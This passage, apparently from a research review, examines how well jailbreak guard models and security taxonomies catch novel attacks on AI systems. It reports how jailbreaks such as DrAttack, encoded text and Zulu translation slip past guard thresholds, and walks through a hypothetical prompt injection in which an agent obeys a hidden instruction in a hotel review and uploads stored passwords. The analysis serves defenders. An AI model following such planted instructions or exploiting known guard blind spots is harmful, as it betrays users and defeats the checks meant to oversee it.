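The estimates are needed because harmless prompts make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that called every prompt safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it would detect no attacks in either. The estimates assume that each model did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general, so the figures for new attacks could be off by a few points.

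Correcting for the mix of prompts makes little difference to the result for Qwen3Guard, which detected about nine in ten public attacks but only about three in ten new ones. WildGuard and the larger Granite model also did much worse on the new attacks. But most of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop comes from the mix of prompts, since it detected only about a fifth of the attacks in either set.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their performance drops on new attacks. This measure would favour a guard that performs equally badly on everything. The two models with the smallest drops detected the most new attacks, about half of them, but they also judged only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly. A company would learn more by comparing how many new attacks each guard detects at the same false-alarm rate.

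The result for the smaller Granite model also depends on how an application handles answers that give no clear verdict. The model classified 49.9% of harmful prompts as unsafe and 12.5% as safe. The remaining answers, nearly 38%, must have been neither, and Young found that the model sometimes began carrying out the request instead of classifying it. An application that blocks anything other than a clear "safe" would have stopped about 87% of the attacks, but it would also have blocked more harmless prompts.

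### Contamination and the small new set

The drops may be due to contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the public test prompts. Some of the public jailbreaks had been online since 2022 or 2023, so developers could easily have collected them, on purpose or not. Young says the results can't prove contamination. The new prompts also differ in style from most of the public ones, and a guard could fail on an unfamiliar style without having memorised anything.

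Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the style of the public ones would help separate the two explanations. If it also detected 90% of those, contamination would be an unlikely cause, and the problem would be the business and research settings. If its detection rate fell, contamination would be more likely.

The new set of prompts is also small. Young gives it a margin of error of 8.2 points, which is larger than the smaller Granite model's drop. That margin covers only chance variation, not the choice of prompts. Young wrote the prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to work. The results show that guard models have serious gaps, but 30% isn't an estimate of the share of future attacks that Qwen3Guard will detect.

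Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. One example in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (deceiving people into giving up information or access), and many employees have a good reason to ask that. Across all the models, the error rate on the 28 business prompts was 96.8%, and the best model detected a quarter of them. Young reports strong agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, but a guard model trained on a different list of hazards could reasonably classify some of them differently.

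The guard models also often failed on familiar attacks. On jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from real users in 2022 and 2023, the models together made errors 57% of the time. Their error rates were much lower on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of mostly direct requests, ranging from 9% to 28% depending on the category. A company that looks only at a score on a benchmark like this could overestimate its protection against both old and new jailbreaks.

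### Flagging unfamiliar prompts and learning from them

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard in response to Llama Guard's failures. It classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and separately flags those unlike its training data, which is a form of open-set recognition.

The guard is a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers. Yang and colleagues calculated the average position of the safe training prompts and of the unsafe ones, then measured how far a new prompt was from the nearer average. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much ordinary prompts vary:

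d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new prompt's list of numbers, μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes how the numbers vary, separately and together. For a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations it is from the average. If ordinary prompts average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, a prompt at 40 has a distance of 4. The system flags a prompt if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

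Yang and colleagues tested the flag on 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods and on 954 ordinary prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Those figures imply about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The researchers chose a threshold meant to flag about 1%, but they set it using prompts from the model's training data, and new prompts tend to look a little less familiar to the model.

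Yang and colleagues then trained the guard on the flagged jailbreaks. For each method, they kept 50 jailbreaks for testing and used the others to update the guard one at a time, changing only a small part of the model. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates, and at most 38, to reach its best detection rate for a method. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four and at most 44.

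| Test | Result |
|---|---:|
| Llama Guard without updates, on three methods | 12% to 50% detected |
| AdaptiveGuard after learning all ten methods in turn | 100% detected |
| The same, with training on each method stopped at 95% | 98% detected on average |
| AdaptiveGuard on ordinary prompts after updates (median F1) | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B on ordinary prompts after updates (median F1) | 80% |

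Updating a guard model can make it worse at what it was originally trained to do, but AdaptiveGuard's score on ordinary prompts varied by only 0.4 points. Each update took 0.6 seconds. A company could therefore respond to a new jailbreak within minutes of someone confirming a few examples, which is much faster than waiting for the next edition of a threat taxonomy.

The experiment did not include the confirmation step. Every unfamiliar prompt in it was an attack, so the guard could learn to block whatever it had flagged without blocking anything harmless. One of the ten methods was translating harmful requests into Zulu. After training on these requests, a guard could detect 100% of them by blocking everything in Zulu, including a customer's question about a bill. Yang and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts in unfamiliar forms, although they worked with Transurban, a toll-road company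 whose assistant receives billing questions.

The jailbreaks weren't completely unfamiliar either, because the researchers had trained the guard on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection to teach it what an unusual prompt looks like. They also used only flagged jailbreaks for the updates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with attacks that aren't flagged.

### The same attack at two thresholds

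A guard can also miss an attack because of where its developers set the threshold. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a fast guard that gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those at or above 0.25. They tested it on three families of attack that were not in its training data:

| Attack family | Prompts | Average score | Detected at 0.25 | Detected at 0.03 |
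|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG-style suffixes | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded text | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

DrAttack hides a request inside a harmless-looking structure. The guard missed all 60 examples at the default threshold and caught all 60 at the lower one. It caught 75% at a threshold of 0.04 and none at 0.07. At 0.25, the lack of alerts would have suggested that nobody was using this attack, even though the guard's scores contained some evidence of it.

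Ahmed and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after seeing how DrAttack scored. A company facing a new family of attacks wouldn't know which threshold to use, since that family might score 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues also report that the lower threshold raised no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. That conflicts with their main results, in which 4.8% of the prompts the same classifier blocked at 0.25 were harmless, so some harmless prompts must have scored above 0.25. It remains unclear how many harmless prompts the lower threshold would block.

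The guard also had specific help with these three families, because it looks for signs of them and decodes encoded text before scoring a prompt. Without the decoding step, it detected only 7% of the encoded prompts, close to Llama Guard's 12% in the test by Yang and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts that show signs of a structured attack such as DrAttack. This would limit false alarms, but the guard would still apply the default threshold to attacks without those signs.

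Sending prompts with middling scores to an analyst can work even when the guard doesn't recognise the attack. If most harmless prompts score below 0.01, a sudden cluster around 0.05 is worth investigating whatever its cause. A company would have to measure how many harmless prompts in its own traffic fall in that range.

### Putting a list of jailbreaks in the prompt

Since Llama Guard's categories describe harms, adding a list of attack methods might help a guard detect harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They first asked 48 students to attack an Italian language model in conversation, and sorted the students' methods into seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the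 user was attempting a jailbreak, with and without this taxonomy in the prompt.

| GPT-5's result | Dialogues |
|---|---:|
| Detected both with and without the taxonomy | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 15 dialogues whose result changed, 13 went from missed to detected and 2 went from detected to missed. If the taxonomy made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

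But the improvement may not come from the categories. All 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so a prompt that only made GPT-5 more suspicious would also have raised the detection rate, and there were no harmless dialogues to reveal extra false alarms. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same exercise, so the test shows how the taxonomy helps detect attacks they had already seen.

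GPT-5 could often detect an attack but was much worse at naming the methods used. In a separate test on the same dialogues, it identified on average only 26% of the families present when given the taxonomy and 22% without it. The researchers could test how GPT-5 handles an unlisted method by deleting one family from the prompt and checking whether it still detects the dialogues that use that family.

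### Guards that read a written policy

A company can also replace the standard list of hazards with its own rules. Inan and colleagues tested an early version of this by giving Llama Guard the categories of an OpenAI moderation dataset. They used a measure that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, on which a perfect guard scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own list and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. When the prompt also included descriptions and two to four examples per category, it scored 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own classifier, although the two lists already had a lot in common.

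Newer guards are designed to read policies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers supply the policy each time they run the model and can revise it without training a new classifier. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. Its guard reads up to 100 rules and a record of the agent's actions, including tool calls, and lists the rules the agent broke.

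Their comparison shows how poorly a fixed list handles harms it doesn't include. A company might forbid its agent to promise refunds, for instance, but a promised refund isn't on a standard list of hazards. The table gives the share of rule violations that each guard detected on two tests with custom rules:

| Guard model | DynaBench | AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.9% | 27.4% |
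| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2.3% | 26.2% |
| DynaGuard 4B | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 68.9% | 73.0% |

DynaGuard accepts custom rules, while Qwen3Guard uses a fixed list of hazards. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate model in Young's test, but it missed almost every violation in DynaBench because most of the rules there were unrelated to the hazards on its list. Everything it did flag there was a real violation.

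Even a guard model built to work with any policy does best on policies like those it was trained on. AdaGuard's 4B model classified 89.3% of cases correctly on AdaptiveSafety, which Feng and colleagues created along with the model, but only 71.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard 8B classified 80.1% correctly on DynaBench, which its developers created, but only 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety. A company with unusual rules should therefore test a guard model on its own cases before relying on published figures.

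OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model matched the correct labels for all the policies in its prompt in only 46.3% of cases. This measure is strict, because a model that judges each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than a model reading the policy, so a company that uses the second approach gives up some accuracy to be able to change its rules quickly.

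### What a written policy can cover

A policy can cover anything that a company can describe and that appears in the guard's input. After the weekend of fare searches, the travel company could add a rule against requests that make the agent repeat paid searches without limit. The rule would take a minute to write and cover other wordings of the same request. A guard that reads only messages would have to predict the repeated searches from the request, while one like AdaGuard could detect them in the agent's record.

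The company couldn't have written that rule before thinking of the attack. When an agent breaks no rule in the policy, the correct answer in the AdaGuard training data is a code meaning that no rule applies, much like Llama Guard's "safe". A broader rule, such as "flag anything that wastes the company's money", might have caught the fare search, but the guard would then have to decide whether a customer who compares forty hotels is wasting money. The detection rates for specific rules don't show how well a guard would apply such a broad one.

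A guard can also misapply a rule that covers the case exactly. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) gave six language models a complete written policy of seven conditions and tested how well they checked unlock requests against it. Two of the models allowed more than 40% of the unauthorised requests, and another rejected 40% of the legitimate ones. In many of the failures, a model accepted a value that only resembled the one the policy required. A conventional program that checked the conditions exactly allowed no unauthorised requests.

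Longer policies also require a person or a system to choose the relevant part. *Jev-Guard* (2026) organises policies as a tree that users can edit. The guard first picks a branch, such as privacy or cybersecurity, and then judges the case by that branch's rules. On 7,033 test cases, it chose the right policy 93.1% of the time and gave the right safety verdict 93.7% of the time, and the whole process took about a quarter of a second. Users can add a branch as soon as they learn of a new attack. Until they do, a guard that has to choose a branch will judge the attack by the nearest existing policy, even if it fits poorly.

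Limits on computing power can also bring back the reliance on a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI's internal policy-reading model needs too much computing power to run on all the content on the company's platform, so smaller, faster classifiers first select the content it should assess. If these classifiers were trained only on known types of attack and pass a new one as harmless, the policy-reading model may never assess it.

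## How do attack lists shape what a security team is alerted to?

Besides running guard models, a company's security team uses monitoring software to search logs from laptops, servers and agents for signs of attack. Vendors of this software usually tag their detection rules with ATT&CK techniques. These tags can affect whether anyone looks at a rule's results, though they don't affect whether the rule matches.

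### From a log entry to an analyst

Suppose that in August 2026 the travel company's agent reads a hotel review containing a hidden instruction. It follows the instruction by opening a file of stored passwords and uploading them to an outside website. The agent's log has an entry for the review.

An analyst will be alerted to that entry only if the company collects the log. Security Onion's *Sigma Logsource Coverage*, a guide to a free monitoring platform, says some rules "will never fire" because nobody collects the logs they need. The log also has to contain the right fields. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes. Those logs don't contain file hashes, so such a search finds nothing even when there has been an attack.

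A detection rule then has to match the entry. Suppose the company has a rule for web pages that tell a model to ignore its instructions, and the rule matches the review. The rule's author would normally tag it with an ATT&CK technique, which belongs to one or more tactics. But in August 2026 ATT&CK had no technique for prompt injection, so the author left the tag blank.

The software also has to decide which alerts an analyst should see first. One way is to look for machines where an attacker seems to be pursuing several goals. The rule in Elastic's *Alerts in Different ATT&CK Tactics by Host* runs every hour and checks the last eight hours of alerts on each machine. It raises a high-severity alert if at least two different rules have matched and their tags cover at least three tactics. The travel company's server has these alerts:

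| Alert | Tactic |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a web page | None |
| Stored passwords opened | Credential Access |
| Upload to an unknown website | Exfiltration |

Three rules have matched, but they cover only two tactics, so Elastic's rule doesn't raise the high-severity alert. It would have if the author had tagged the first rule with a technique under the Execution tactic. The three alerts are still in the queue, and an analyst may get to them, but nothing marks them as parts of one attack.

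An earlier version of Elastic's *Multiple Alerts in Different ATT&CK Tactics on a Single Host* rule ignored untagged alerts. The current version includes them when it counts rules, but not when it counts tactics. It also leaves out low-risk alerts and every alert from a machine-learning rule. These exclusions probably spare analysts many false alarms, but they can hide an attack that only an anomaly detector detected.

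Other ways of ranking alerts don't need tags. Splunk, another monitoring vendor, gives three example alerts, two of which work without ATT&CK. The first fires when risk points total more than 100 within 24 hours. The second fires when three types of data source produce events from the same machine within three days. The third depends on ATT&CK because it counts tactics over seven days. If the travel company gave each of its three rules 40 points, the total of 120 would be enough for the first alert. But someone still has to choose the points, and may give too few to an event they can't classify.

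### Technique coverage

Tags also influence which rules a team writes. Many teams measure their monitoring by technique coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques with at least one detection rule. They often show it as a chart with green squares for covered techniques and red squares for gaps. An attack that isn't in ATT&CK has no square, so a team trying to turn the chart green has no prompt to write a rule for it.

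Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether coverage is a good measure of security. They compared the tags on the rules that Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic supplied in October 2022 with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. They left out sub-techniques, as well as untagged rules, which were mostly simple lists of blocked addresses.

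| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tagged rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Techniques with a high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |
| Techniques with a high-severity rule | 46% | No severity scores | 26% |

Removing the rules that Splunk and Elastic rate as low or medium risk cut each product's coverage by about half. Analysts are less likely to investigate alerts from those rules. Carbon Black doesn't publish risk scores, and filtering its rules by severity instead reduced coverage much less. This difference doesn't show that Carbon Black is the better product, because each vendor sets its own scores.

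A green square also looks the same whether a technique has one rule or a hundred. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, the use of trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. In each product, 10% to 13% of techniques had only one rule.

Buying a second product fills fewer gaps than a customer might expect, because the vendors concentrated on similar techniques. The three products together covered 138 techniques (72%), leaving 53 with no rule in any of them. Sigma, a public collection with many contributors, covered 79% with 2,195 rules, but Virkud and colleagues analysed it separately because its rules may not all go through the same quality checks.

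### Techniques that are hard to turn into rules

Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each of the 53 techniques and agreed on likely reasons for the missing rules, with more than one reason for some techniques.

The most common reason, which applied to 21 techniques, was that no effective detection method existed. MITRE itself said so for 14 of them. In one, malware checks that it is on the intended victim's computer before doing anything harmful. It might read the computer's name or language settings, but many ordinary programs do the same, so a rule for that behaviour would raise constant false alarms.

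Other techniques leave no traces on the laptops, desktops and servers that these products monitor. Thirteen target other infrastructure, and eight involve outside platforms. For example, an attacker who studies a company's staff on social media never touches the company's computers. Another nine techniques depend on which applications a customer uses, so a vendor can't write one rule for everybody. Detecting four of the techniques requires following a chain of events, but most rules check one event at a time.

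These explanations come from the researchers, not the vendors, and the researchers found none for two of the techniques. They also judged nine of MITRE's suggested detection methods too vague to use. MITRE has since replaced ATT&CK's detection notes with structured "detection strategies", introduced in October 2025. A year later, ATT&CK had 703 of them for company networks, almost one for every technique and sub-technique. Better instructions may fix some of the vague cases, but a company's logs still won't show an attacker reading social media.

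Leaving a square red can therefore be a sensible decision, since 100% coverage would require some very noisy rules. A vendor would have similar trouble covering the travel company's fare search, because only the company knows how many searches are normal.

### Different tags for the same command

Even where products have rules for the same threat, vendors often tag those rules with different techniques. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a criminal group, that at least two of the three vendors named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two vendors had used any of the same techniques, and the vendors agreed completely on only one threat.

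Some disagreement is natural, because a criminal group does many things and each vendor may detect a different one. But the tags also differed when the rules matched exactly the same event. For example, all three products would alert on one short command that sends text to a "named pipe", a channel through which Windows programs communicate. Attackers can use a named pipe to borrow another account's permissions.

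| Product | Technique tags | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Access Token Manipulation | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation |
| Splunk | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Create or Modify System Process | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation |

Carbon Black tagged the command with the same technique as Elastic. All these tags are defensible, since the command does several things. But a ranking that counts tactics would count two towards its threshold with Elastic's tags and three with Splunk's.

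In another case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic filed the activity under Command and Control, and Splunk filed it under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would look for someone controlling the computer remotely, while an analyst using Splunk would look for stolen data.

A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that this variety might even be good. That seems right when an experienced analyst uses a tag to start an investigation. The variety is a bigger problem for coverage figures, because two products can detect the same command and mark different techniques as covered.

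### Counting the ways to perform a technique

In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with security companies and their customers, proposed a more detailed measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) defines an "implementation" as a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, a scheduled task in Windows runs a program at a set time. An attacker can create one by using PowerShell, running schtasks.exe, loading an XML file or editing the Registry directly. These methods leave different traces, so a rule that detects one may miss the others.

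Implementation coverage is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, but a chart of technique coverage would show the technique in green, as covered.

The measure comes with two quality scores. Robustness is how hard a rule's signal is for an attacker to avoid, and precision is how well that signal separates attacks from harmless activity. A rule that matches one file name may be precise, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. A rule that matches every new scheduled task is harder to avoid, but legitimate software creates such tasks too.

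*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs, concludes that ATT&CK tags alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage. This supports what Virkud and colleagues found with a different method.

Implementation coverage is still a share of known methods. The Center built its catalogue from the techniques and examples in ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small test attacks. A team that detected all eight known implementations of a technique would score 100% even if attackers were using a ninth. If researchers found four more, a team that detected two of the original eight would drop from 25% to 17%, though its rules were no worse. For an attack outside ATT&CK, the catalogue has no implementations to count.

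The Center also used a language model to extract implementations from its sources. Iyer and colleagues found that Gemini tended to overlook lesser-known attacks in research papers, so this catalogue is worth checking for the same problem. The robustness score may be more useful against unknown methods, because a signal that attackers can't easily avoid may also appear when they use an unrecorded method.

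Teams can also measure what their rules achieve. Cunningham (2026), writing for the Center about techniques that can look like ordinary administration, asks defenders to try the Center's guidance on one or two of these techniques and track false positives, analysts' workload and missed detections. False positives and workload are fairly easy to measure, but a team can count a missed detection only after learning about the attack some other way.

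### What ATT&CK 19 and 20 did to existing rules

MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, with version 19 of ATT&CK. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth took over the old tactic's code, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. Companies' detection rules still matched the same events, but the rules' tags could now be wrong.

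One Carbon Black rule in the study by Virkud and colleagues looks for someone using a Windows tool to clear logs. Its technique belonged to TA0005, but deleting logs now counts as Defense Impairment. If nobody updates the tag, a dashboard that looks up TA0005 will show the activity as Stealth, the code's current name. OWASP's reused codes can similarly cause one risk to be mislabeled as another.

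A dashboard that stores the old name doesn't show the distinction MITRE introduced between attackers hiding and attackers disabling security tools. Fluency Security's *Apex MSSP·May 1–31, 2026·Coverage Report* (2026), which may be a sample and not a real customer's report, still puts 995 rule matches, or 40.6%, under Defense Evasion, so a reader can't tell how many were of each kind.

Updating the tags can also change which machines get priority. Suppose a server has one alert for running a malicious script, one for disguising a program and one for switching off antivirus software. Under version 18, these alerts covered two tactics, Execution and Defense Evasion. With the updated tags they cover three, enough to trigger Elastic's high-severity alert. A team could see more of these high-severity alerts after the update even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

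Some technique codes changed too. Hermes Codex, an anonymous analysis, advises teams to move rules from T1562, Impair Defenses, to T1685. That could be a lot of work, because T1562 was among the ten techniques with the most rules in the 2022 data. Monitoring products may also take a long time to adopt a new version. When Practical 365's *Showcase of the Value of MITRE ATT&CK Within a Typical Microsoft Environment* examined Microsoft Sentinel, the product was using version 13 of ATT&CK although version 16 was out. Customers who depended on its built-in list lacked the techniques added in the three later versions.

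Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK, released in October 2026, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees counts nine additions, including prompt injection, in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. The travel company could now tag its rule for hidden instructions as prompt injection. The tag would supply the missing third tactic unless MITRE lists prompt injection only under Credential Access or Exfiltration. But someone at the company has to add the tag, because a new ATT&CK release doesn't edit customers' rules.

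New techniques also lower a team's coverage percentage. A team with rules for 111 of the 222 techniques in version 19 of ATT&CK had 50% coverage, and the same rules cover 48.9% of the 227 in version 20. The new gaps are useful because they show the team which newly listed attacks it has no rule for, though a manager may see the lower percentage as a decline.

### Tags on alerts about AI

There is little public evidence about how companies tag alerts involving AI systems, but Splunk seems to have forced one of its own rules into a category that doesn't fit. "Local LLM Framework DNS Query", dated July 2026, looks for computers contacting services connected with running language models locally. Splunk tags it T1590, Gather Victim Network Information, a technique for scouting a target before an attack, even though the activity may just be an employee downloading a model to try it out.

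Splunk also classes the rule as "Hunting", a type meant to help analysts search for threats rather than to raise alerts directly. A coverage chart that counted every tagged rule would therefore mark T1590 as covered because of this rule, even though it detects something else and may never alert anyone.

Tools built around AI attacks are still developing separately. Sigma's list of related projects includes Agent Threat Rules, an open format for detecting threats to AI agents. A separate format may describe prompts and tool calls better, but a company would need to match its categories with ATT&CK tactics before Elastic's rule could count its alerts alongside others. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, has pages for indirect prompt injection (*Indirect*) and Agentic Resource Consumption, but neither links to any countermeasures yet.

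ATT&CK seems to work better for attackers who use AI as a tool. Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found examples of all 14 tactics in the ATT&CK version it used. This shows that ATT&CK can describe a wide range of AI-assisted hacking. But Anthropic chose those accounts because it had enough detail to map them, so the results don't show how much AI-assisted hacking falls outside ATT&CK.

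### Why teams still use tags

Tags save analysts a lot of time. Someone who hasn't seen an alert before can look up its technique, read how it has been used and check what attackers often do next. Analysts at different companies can compare cases without learning each other's product names. Practitioners at a cyber risk company told Virkud and colleagues that ATT&CK was valuable for explaining incidents, though not for predicting them. They also said some of their customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

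Ranking by tactics is useful because a large company may have thousands of alerts that mean little individually, and no team can read them all. A machine with signs of password theft, remote control and data leaving the network deserves attention before one with three failed logins. The ranking works badly for an attack with untagged steps, but a team could also miss that attack in an unranked queue.

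Tags also make some gaps easy to find. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* lists the number of rules for each technique in each of four collections. A team that has no rule for a technique can see which collections do and adapt one of their rules. Without common tags, someone would have to read thousands of rules to make the same comparison.

A team can keep most of these benefits while reducing the disadvantage to untagged alerts. Since Elastic's rule counts tactics and not techniques, an author who finds no suitable technique could still tag the tactic, which is the attacker's apparent goal. An author could reasonably have chosen Execution for the hidden instruction in the hotel review months before ATT&CK listed prompt injection. The team could also use Splunk's point totals alongside the tactic count, so that an untagged alert can still help move a machine to the top of the queue.

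## What happens in incident response and reporting when no category fits?

When an analyst decides that an alert is a real incident, someone has to choose what to do, who should do it, how urgent it is and whom to tell. Many companies let the incident's category settle all four. The travel company might use a table like this:

| Category | First step | Team | Severity depends on | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
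| Prompt injection | Search what the agent read for hidden instructions | Security | What the agent had access to | One working day |
| Data leakage | Find out whose data left | Privacy | Number of customers affected | 72 hours to tell an EU regulator |
| Poisoning | Restore an earlier copy of the data | Data engineering | Number of answers affected | Two working days |
| Harmful content | Withdraw the answer | Customer service | Number of people who saw it | Four hours |

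The 72 hours is a real deadline, which EU data protection law sets for most breaches of personal data. The rest is invented.

The fare-search attack looks minor in every row, even though it costs the company $1,800 an hour. It gets a low severity as a prompt injection, because the agent had access only to a search service, and the lowest possible severity as a data leak, because no customer data leaked. Forcing an attack into a category can therefore push an expensive incident to the bottom of the queue and send staff to look for the wrong cause. If the analyst leaves the category blank, the ticketing software may have no team to send the case to, and no deadline starts.

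### What the published guidance prescribes

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the usual process for security incidents to AI. Each of its playbooks is a step-by-step plan for one type of incident. A playbook starts with the incident type, then covers how to detect the incident, judge its severity, contain it, repair the damage and tell people. During triage, the first assessment of a case, responders choose from 20 types in five groups (data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction), none of which has an "other" option.

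The fare search would fit one of the 20 categories, "API/Service Abuse", but none of the six sample playbooks covers it, so a company can find the right category and still have no plan. Five of the playbooks deal with poisoned data or injected instructions, and the sixth deals with stolen cloud credentials. The framework's executive summary has a different list, with 11 types in four groups. Model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, is only on the shorter list, and rogue agents are only on the longer one, so two colleagues working from different chapters could label the same case differently.

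Much of the advice works without a category, though. Responders set the priority by impact. In every kind of incident, the same people decide whether to take a model offline, an engineer does the work, and the incident commander is accountable for it. Some containment steps depend on how the system is built. For an agent, responders disable its tools and tighten its permissions, and for a system that searches documents, they quarantine the source. Responders usually know whether the system is an agent even when they can't identify the attack.

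The framework has no separate procedure for an unfamiliar incident. Staff don't ask whether the technique was known or new until the review, a week or two after they have resolved the case. They can then update the playbooks and submit the technique to ATLAS. A second attack of the same kind could easily arrive before then, so it would help to let the analyst mark an incident "no category fits" during triage.

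CISA's guidance is mostly about sharing information. CISA (2025) published a playbook in January for its partners in government and industry, who share information voluntarily. They can report suspicious behaviour as well as confirmed attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. This suits an unlisted attack because a company can describe what it saw before anyone has named it. CISA then analyses the report and adds context from other sources. Its staff may notice that three companies have reported the same unusual behaviour, which none of them could have discovered alone.

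*AI Incident Response Sketching Problem Space*, a set of undated NIST slides, proposes a much simpler division between attacks on AI systems and harm that results when people misuse AI or it malfunctions. The second class doesn't require an adversary, so it can include the break-ins by agents under test that are hard to describe in ATLAS. Two classes are too few for choosing a playbook, but they could determine which team takes the case first.

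### Verizon's "Everything Else"

Verizon, the telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of security incidents and breaches, which are incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data. In 2014 it introduced nine patterns, such as lost devices and denial of service, and put the remaining incidents into "Everything Else". The table shows how much fell outside the named patterns.

| Report | Data covered | Incidents outside | Breaches outside |
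|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | Previous ten years | 8% | – |
| 2019 | All years so far | 1.5% | 12% |
| 2020 | All years so far | 6% | 12% |
| 2020 | That year's data | 15% | 22% |
| 2021, with new patterns | That year's data | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The figures come from Verizon's *Incident Classification Patterns Subsets* (2019), *Incident classification* (2020), and *Incident Classification Patterns* (2021). The all-years totals are hard to compare between reports. Verizon's collection grew by about 34,000 incidents between the 2019 and 2020 reports. If 15% of those had fallen outside the patterns, "Everything Else" would have gained about 5,000 incidents, but the percentages imply a gain of nearly 19,000, so Verizon must also have added or re-sorted older cases.

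In the 2020 figures, more than a fifth of breaches fitted no pattern, and "Everything Else" was among the top three patterns in several industries. Verizon (2020) traced the growth of "Everything Else" to phishing, in which attackers deceive people with fake messages. None of the nine patterns was defined by deceiving a person.

Verizon could find this out because, besides assigning each incident a pattern, its analysts had recorded who acted, what the actor did, which asset was affected and how. A phishing case in "Everything Else" therefore looked like other phishing cases in every field except the pattern.

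In 2021 Verizon rebuilt the patterns from those fields. It applied a form of clustering, in which software groups similar records, to more than 800,000 rows. The team kept 517 of the almost 2,600 columns and gave recent incidents more weight. The software produced eight groups of breaches and ten of incidents, which people then examined, combined and named. Social Engineering and System Intrusion were new patterns, while Crimeware, Cyber-Espionage, Point of Sale and Payment Card Skimmers disappeared.

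The revision moved skimmers, devices that copy bank cards, from their own named category into "Everything Else". The skimmer category was small by then, since Verizon counted only 129 incidents and 38 breaches in all of "Everything Else" that year.

The fall from 22% to 0.7% is partly due to Verizon fitting the new patterns to much of the same data. A small residual category can also mean the named ones are too broad. System Intrusion, which covers complex attacks using malware or hacking, made up 53% of breaches in the 2025 report and 61% in 2026, according to SOCRadar (2026). A new kind of attack could now be harder to notice there than it would have been in "Everything Else".

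### Two ways to collect AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that takes reports from journalists, researchers and users. Editors review each report and can add labels from several taxonomies, as Piao, Li and Woods explain in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). The database held 1,130 incidents in December 2024. An event qualifies if it involves an AI system and an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. It gets a number before editors add any labels, as with CVE and CWE, so an event that no taxonomy describes still has a record to which people can attach later reports. The database keeps a separate list, called "issues", for risks that have not yet harmed anyone.

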